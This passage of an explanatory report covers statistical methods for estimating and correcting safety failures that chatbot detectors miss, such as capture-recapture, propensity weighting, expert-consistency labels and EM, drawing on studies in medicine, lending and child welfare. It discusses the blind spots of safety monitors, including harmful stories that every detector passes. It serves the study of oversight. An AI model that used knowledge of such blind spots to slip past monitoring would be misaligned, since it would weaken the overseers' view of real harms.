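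| Both kinds pooled | 800 | 100 | 90 | 889 |

Calculating each kind separately removes the bias, but the indirect estimate then depends on an overlap of one or two conversations. With seven indirect reports, the estimate would be 280 if one conversation overlapped and 140 if two did. With no overlap, the formula would give no estimate. The company also has to know which differences between failures matter before it can separate them.

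The estimate can also be too high if users mostly report failures that the detector is bad at finding, such as needless refusals, because the lists then share too few cases. With 60 shared cases instead of 90, the estimate would be 1,333. The lists must also contain only confirmed failures, so user reports need checking. Crowdworkers disagreed with about half of BlenderBot 3 users' thumbs-down ratings.

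Two detectors are a poor pair of sources if they learned from the same teacher. In the example that began this section, suppose self-assessment flags 20% of the harmful conversations that the stronger classifier misses. It then finds 664 in all, 624 of which the stronger classifier also flagged. Capture-recapture would estimate the total at about 851, when the true total is 1,000. A random human audit is a better second source because its sample doesn't depend on what detectors flagged or users reported, although it will usually find too few failures for a precise estimate.

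Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts for break-ins included a small check of this kind, since it found all four known incidents again. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a recall as low as 47%. This limit assumes that the known incidents were no easier to find than the unknown ones, which may not hold because earlier searches had already found these four.

Some failures may have no chance of appearing on either list, such as when a user gets harmful help, likes the answer and worded the request in a way that no detector catches. Capture-recapture can't count these cases, however long the lists grow, but a random audit can if the company kept the text and the reviewer recognises the harm.

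## Statistical corrections for selective labels and how they have been tested

Researchers have developed several corrections for selective labels, mostly for lending, medicine and child welfare. Each makes up for the missing labels with an assumption about how people or software selected the labeled cases. If that assumption is wrong for chatbot traffic, the correction can leave the bias in place or make it worse.

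### Weighting by the chance of a flag

Inverse-probability weighting gives each known failure a weight of one divided by its chance of getting a flag. In the invented example, the detector catches 95% of explicit failures and 20% of indirect ones, so the weights are 1/0.95 (about 1.05) and 1/0.20 (5). The weighted totals match the true ones:

760 / 0.95 = 800 explicit failures

40 / 0.20 = 200 indirect failures.

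In that example, retraining cut flagged failures by 86% but all failures by only 74%. If the company tested the new model on flagged failures kept out of training, applying the weights would correct the estimated reduction from 86% to 74%.

In training, the company multiplies each example's loss by its weight, so an indirect example counts almost five times as much as an explicit one. This gives the existing indirect examples more influence but adds no new ones. If all 40 indirect failures are stories about sleeping pills, the weighted data still contains nothing about harmful translations.

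The method assumes that the flagged failures of each kind resemble the missed ones. A detector with a fixed threshold makes this assumption less plausible, because it either always flags a given text or never does. A recall of 20% on indirect failures may then mean that the detector always catches one fifth of them and never catches the rest. For those it never catches, the weight would be 1/0, and there would be no flagged cases to apply it to. If the company gives every flagged indirect failure a weight of 5, the total is correctly 200, but the weighted sample represents only the kinds the detector can catch.

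The company also has to know the recall for each kind of failure, which requires auditing unflagged conversations. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, calls setting accurate selection probabilities a major remaining challenge.

Large weights cause another problem. A common measure of the information left in a weighted sample is its effective size:

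(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

The 800 weighted failures are equivalent to about 543 equally weighted ones. If the detector caught only 1% of the indirect failures, it would flag about two, each with a weight of 100, and the effective size would fall to about 48. By chance, the detector might flag one or three instead of two, which would change the estimate from 200 indirect failures to 100 or 300. A reviewer who mistook one good reply for an indirect failure would add 100 nonexistent failures to the estimate. In training, a single odd example could shift the model's behavior sharply. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, warn that clear-cut rules about whom to test produce such extreme probabilities in medicine. A company can cap the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 20, the two flagged cases would represent 40 failures instead of 200.

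In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested weighting on chatbot replies. They treated GPT-4's scores in a public dataset as the truth, sorted 10,232 replies into 18 topics and simulated users who rated some of them. In the simulation, the chance of a rating varied by topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave one as satisfied users.

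| Method | Estimated share of good replies | Error |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% | |
| Plain average of the ratings | 26.2% | 36 points |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | 25 points |
| Model with assumptions about response rates | 54.8% | 8 points |

When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, weighting was off by just 0.2 points. It failed in the main test because bad replies drew more ratings than good ones on the same topic.

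The most accurate method assumed that satisfied users rate about 7% of replies and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. It needs such assumptions because each topic has three unknowns (the quality of the replies and the two response rates) but only two counts. The test favoured this method, since satisfied users in the simulation also rated 7% of replies on average. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can get both figures from its feedback records, but those records don't separate response rates from quality. For example, if 80% of replies are good and dissatisfied users are four times as likely to respond, the company will see equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

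The researchers also dropped about half of the original replies because their prompts did not fit any topic. A safety team that filtered its data this way could lose its rarest failures.

Weighting helped less in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which examines a test of whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. The test uses only problems the model answered correctly. Weighting by the number of steps in each problem closed 23% of the gap between those problems and the full set, and a more flexible version closed 34%.

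### Filling in labels where experts agree

If hotline workers never investigate a certain kind of call, there are no outcomes to weight. In a 2018 paper on the Allegheny County hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the workers' agreement instead. They trained a model to predict whether a worker would investigate a call. If the predicted chance was below 5%, they recorded the call as one that would not have led to the child's removal from home. They could then apply inverse-probability weights to correct the remaining bias.

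This did not change overall accuracy on the real data, where workers dismissed few calls so confidently, but it clearly helped on the altered data, which had many confident dismissals.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, addressed a weakness in this approach. Only one worker assesses each call, so apparent agreement may come from a single worker who handles most calls of that kind. They estimated how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more, and rejected agreement that depended on only a few people.

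They tested the method on vital signs from real emergency patients, with 20 simulated experts whose decisions determined which outcomes the model could learn from. The scores below show how often a model ranked a patient who needed priority above one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Experts' errors | Outcomes only | Outcomes plus expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about some younger patients without pain | 0.78 | 0.83–0.85 |
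| Half the experts turn away all women | 0.776 | 0.801 |
| All experts turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.779 | 0.796 |
| One expert sees 95% of women and turns them all away | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| All experts turn away all women | 0.695 | 0.594 |

A model trained only on the experts' decisions did worse than both in every row. Adding expert agreement helped unless all the experts shared an absolute bias, in which case the model learned that bias as if it were correct.

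The researchers also applied the method to 46,544 hotline calls and compared the resulting model with one trained only on removals. The investigated calls that their model ranked in the top quarter included more cases in which a social worker confirmed the report or the family received services. The two models predicted removals about equally well. But the researchers could check only investigated calls, so these results do not show whether the filled-in labels for dismissed calls were right.

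The problem in the last row of the table also applies to chatbots. A detector that passes every harmful story is as consistent as the experts who turn away all women, and several detectors trained by the same teacher may agree because they learned the same mistake. The method suits cases that people have read. If several clinicians have independently approved replies that warn against mixing pills and wine, the company could reasonably label similar replies as sound. This would save reviewers time and supply good examples, but it would not find any failures.

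### Comparing reviewers who select different cases

Disagreement between reviewers about which conversations to open can also be useful. If the company assigns conversations to reviewers at random, one reviewer may open a conversation that another would have skipped. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assignment as an instrumental variable, which affects whether a label becomes known but is unrelated to the label itself.

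Suppose two reviewers each receive a random half of the conversations on a troublesome topic. Reviewer A opens 30% of their half and finds failures equal to 6% of that half. Reviewer B opens 60% and finds failures equal to 9%. The true failure rate must be at least 9%, because B found that many. It can't exceed 49%, the rate if the 40% B left unopened were all failures.

To get a single figure, the company can divide the difference in failures found by the difference in conversations opened:

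(9% − 6%) / (60% − 30%) = 10%.

This is correct if the failure rate among conversations that B would open and A would skip is the same as the rate for all conversations on the topic. Chen and colleagues call the general form of this assumption very strong and often implausible, so they also developed a method that needs only the range. It trains a model to do as well as possible in the worst case the range allows.

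They tested both methods on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. Ten simulated loan officers each approved some applications, partly on information missing from the records, and the researchers hid the outcomes of the rest. Inverse-probability weighting did about as well as no correction, because the weights could not account for the missing information. The method based on ranges did best, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on the missing information. It even beat the single-figure method in a simulation that met the stronger assumption, probably because the division greatly magnifies small errors in the estimates.

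A chatbot company can create the necessary differences in flagging rates by randomly assigning conversations to different detector thresholds. The same reviewers should judge all the flagged conversations, because if those reviewing the lower-threshold group judged replies more harshly, the assignment would affect the labels and the method would fail.

However, the ranges are too wide to measure rare failures. If one in 10,000 conversations is a failure, a reviewer who opens 99% of all conversations still gets an upper limit of about 1%, 100 times the true rate.

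### Estimating the missing labels

Expectation-maximisation alternates between guessing the missing labels and retraining the model on the guesses. Chang and Wiens used it for medical data in which doctors tested only some patients and the records listed everyone else as healthy. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict disease from the tested patients.
2. Train another model to estimate each patient's chance of getting a test.
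3. Give each untested patient the first model's estimate as a provisional label, such as a 30% chance of disease.
4. Retrain the first model on the real and provisional labels. For untested patients, an added penalty lowers the estimate, and it does so more if a test was likely. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

With *Q* for the provisional label, *p* for the new estimate and *t* for the chance of a test, the loss for an untested patient is

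−*Q* log *p* − (1 − *Q*) log(1 − *p*) − *Q* log(1 − *pt*).

Considered alone, a 30% estimate would fall in one round to about 23% if the chance of a test was 95%, to 29% if it was 20%, and not at all if it was zero.

Chang and Wiens tested the method on simulated patients and on 5,301 real patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% of the real patients had been tested, so the researchers simulated which results would be missing. The table gives median scores on the same ranking measure as before.

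| Training method | Simulated patients | Sepsis patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treat untested patients as healthy | 0.657 | Below 0.593 |
| Use tested patients only | 0.815 | Below 0.620 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.787 | 0.620 |
| Use all the true labels | Not given | 0.633 |

On the simulated data, the simple method of ignoring untested patients ranked patients best, but expectation-maximisation produced more equal accuracy across groups. On the sepsis data, expectation-maximisation scored highest of the practical methods.

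The method assumes that the recorded features are enough to predict the disease, apart from chance. In the pharmacy example, right and wrong closing times look the same, so a model given only the text can't identify which provisional labels to correct. The zero case also arises with chatbots if a detector never flags harmful stories. The provisional labels for stories then come from what the model learned about other failures, and no flagged story ever corrects them.

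The application closest to language-model safety data is *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains reward models on signs of approval such as copying a reply. A user who doesn't copy a reply may dislike it or may have no use for a copy. The method, ImplicitRM, alternates between estimating how likely each explanation is and updating the reward model.

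One of the three datasets was PKU-SafeRLHF, which rates the severity of harm in replies. Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with inverse-probability weighting and other corrections, and report that ImplicitRM learned accurate reward models and improved the chatbots trained with them, but the feedback was simulated. The proof that the method removes the bias also assumes correct estimates of why users didn't respond, which are hard to get from data on copying alone. If users copy 30% of certain replies, they may like 30% of them and copy every one they like, or like 60% and copy half of those.

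No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied any of these corrections to a company's real flagged conversations and then retrained a chatbot on the result.

### What a chatbot developer can add

A chatbot company can often obtain the missing labels directly. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes how making decisions partly at random gives every case a chance of a label. In university admissions, the paper's example, that means admitting some students whom the university would otherwise reject. A chatbot company only has to read a random sample of conversations, which takes time and raises privacy concerns but doesn't change what happened to the user.

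If reviewers read a random 5% of unflagged conversations, every failure has at least a 5% chance of review and no weight needs to exceed 20. The company sets this sampling rate, so it doesn't have to estimate it. If reviewers read only 0.1%, weights could reach 1,000, and there would be about a four in five chance that reviewers see none of 200 missed failures.

Rateike and colleagues also found that learning general patterns from unlabelled cases made training more stable than relying on weighted labels alone. A company could use its millions of unflagged conversations this way, if its privacy rules allow it.

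The company can also replay each unflagged prompt several times on a new model, which reveals failures that a single logged reply may not. If the model gives dangerous advice one time in ten, ten replays will produce at least one bad reply about 65% of the time. The replies still need a reliable grader, because the old detector would miss the same failures. In a long conversation, the company can replay only up to the first reply that changes.

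A second detector helps if it catches failures that the first one misses. Suppose the first detector catches 20% of indirect failures and the second independently catches 50%. Together they catch 60%, and the weight on each indirect failure falls from 5 to about 1.7. If the second detector catches only explicit failures, that weight stays at 5.

Once reviewers find a few failures of a kind that no detector catches, the company can write replacement replies and generate variants, as in failure-driven synthesis.
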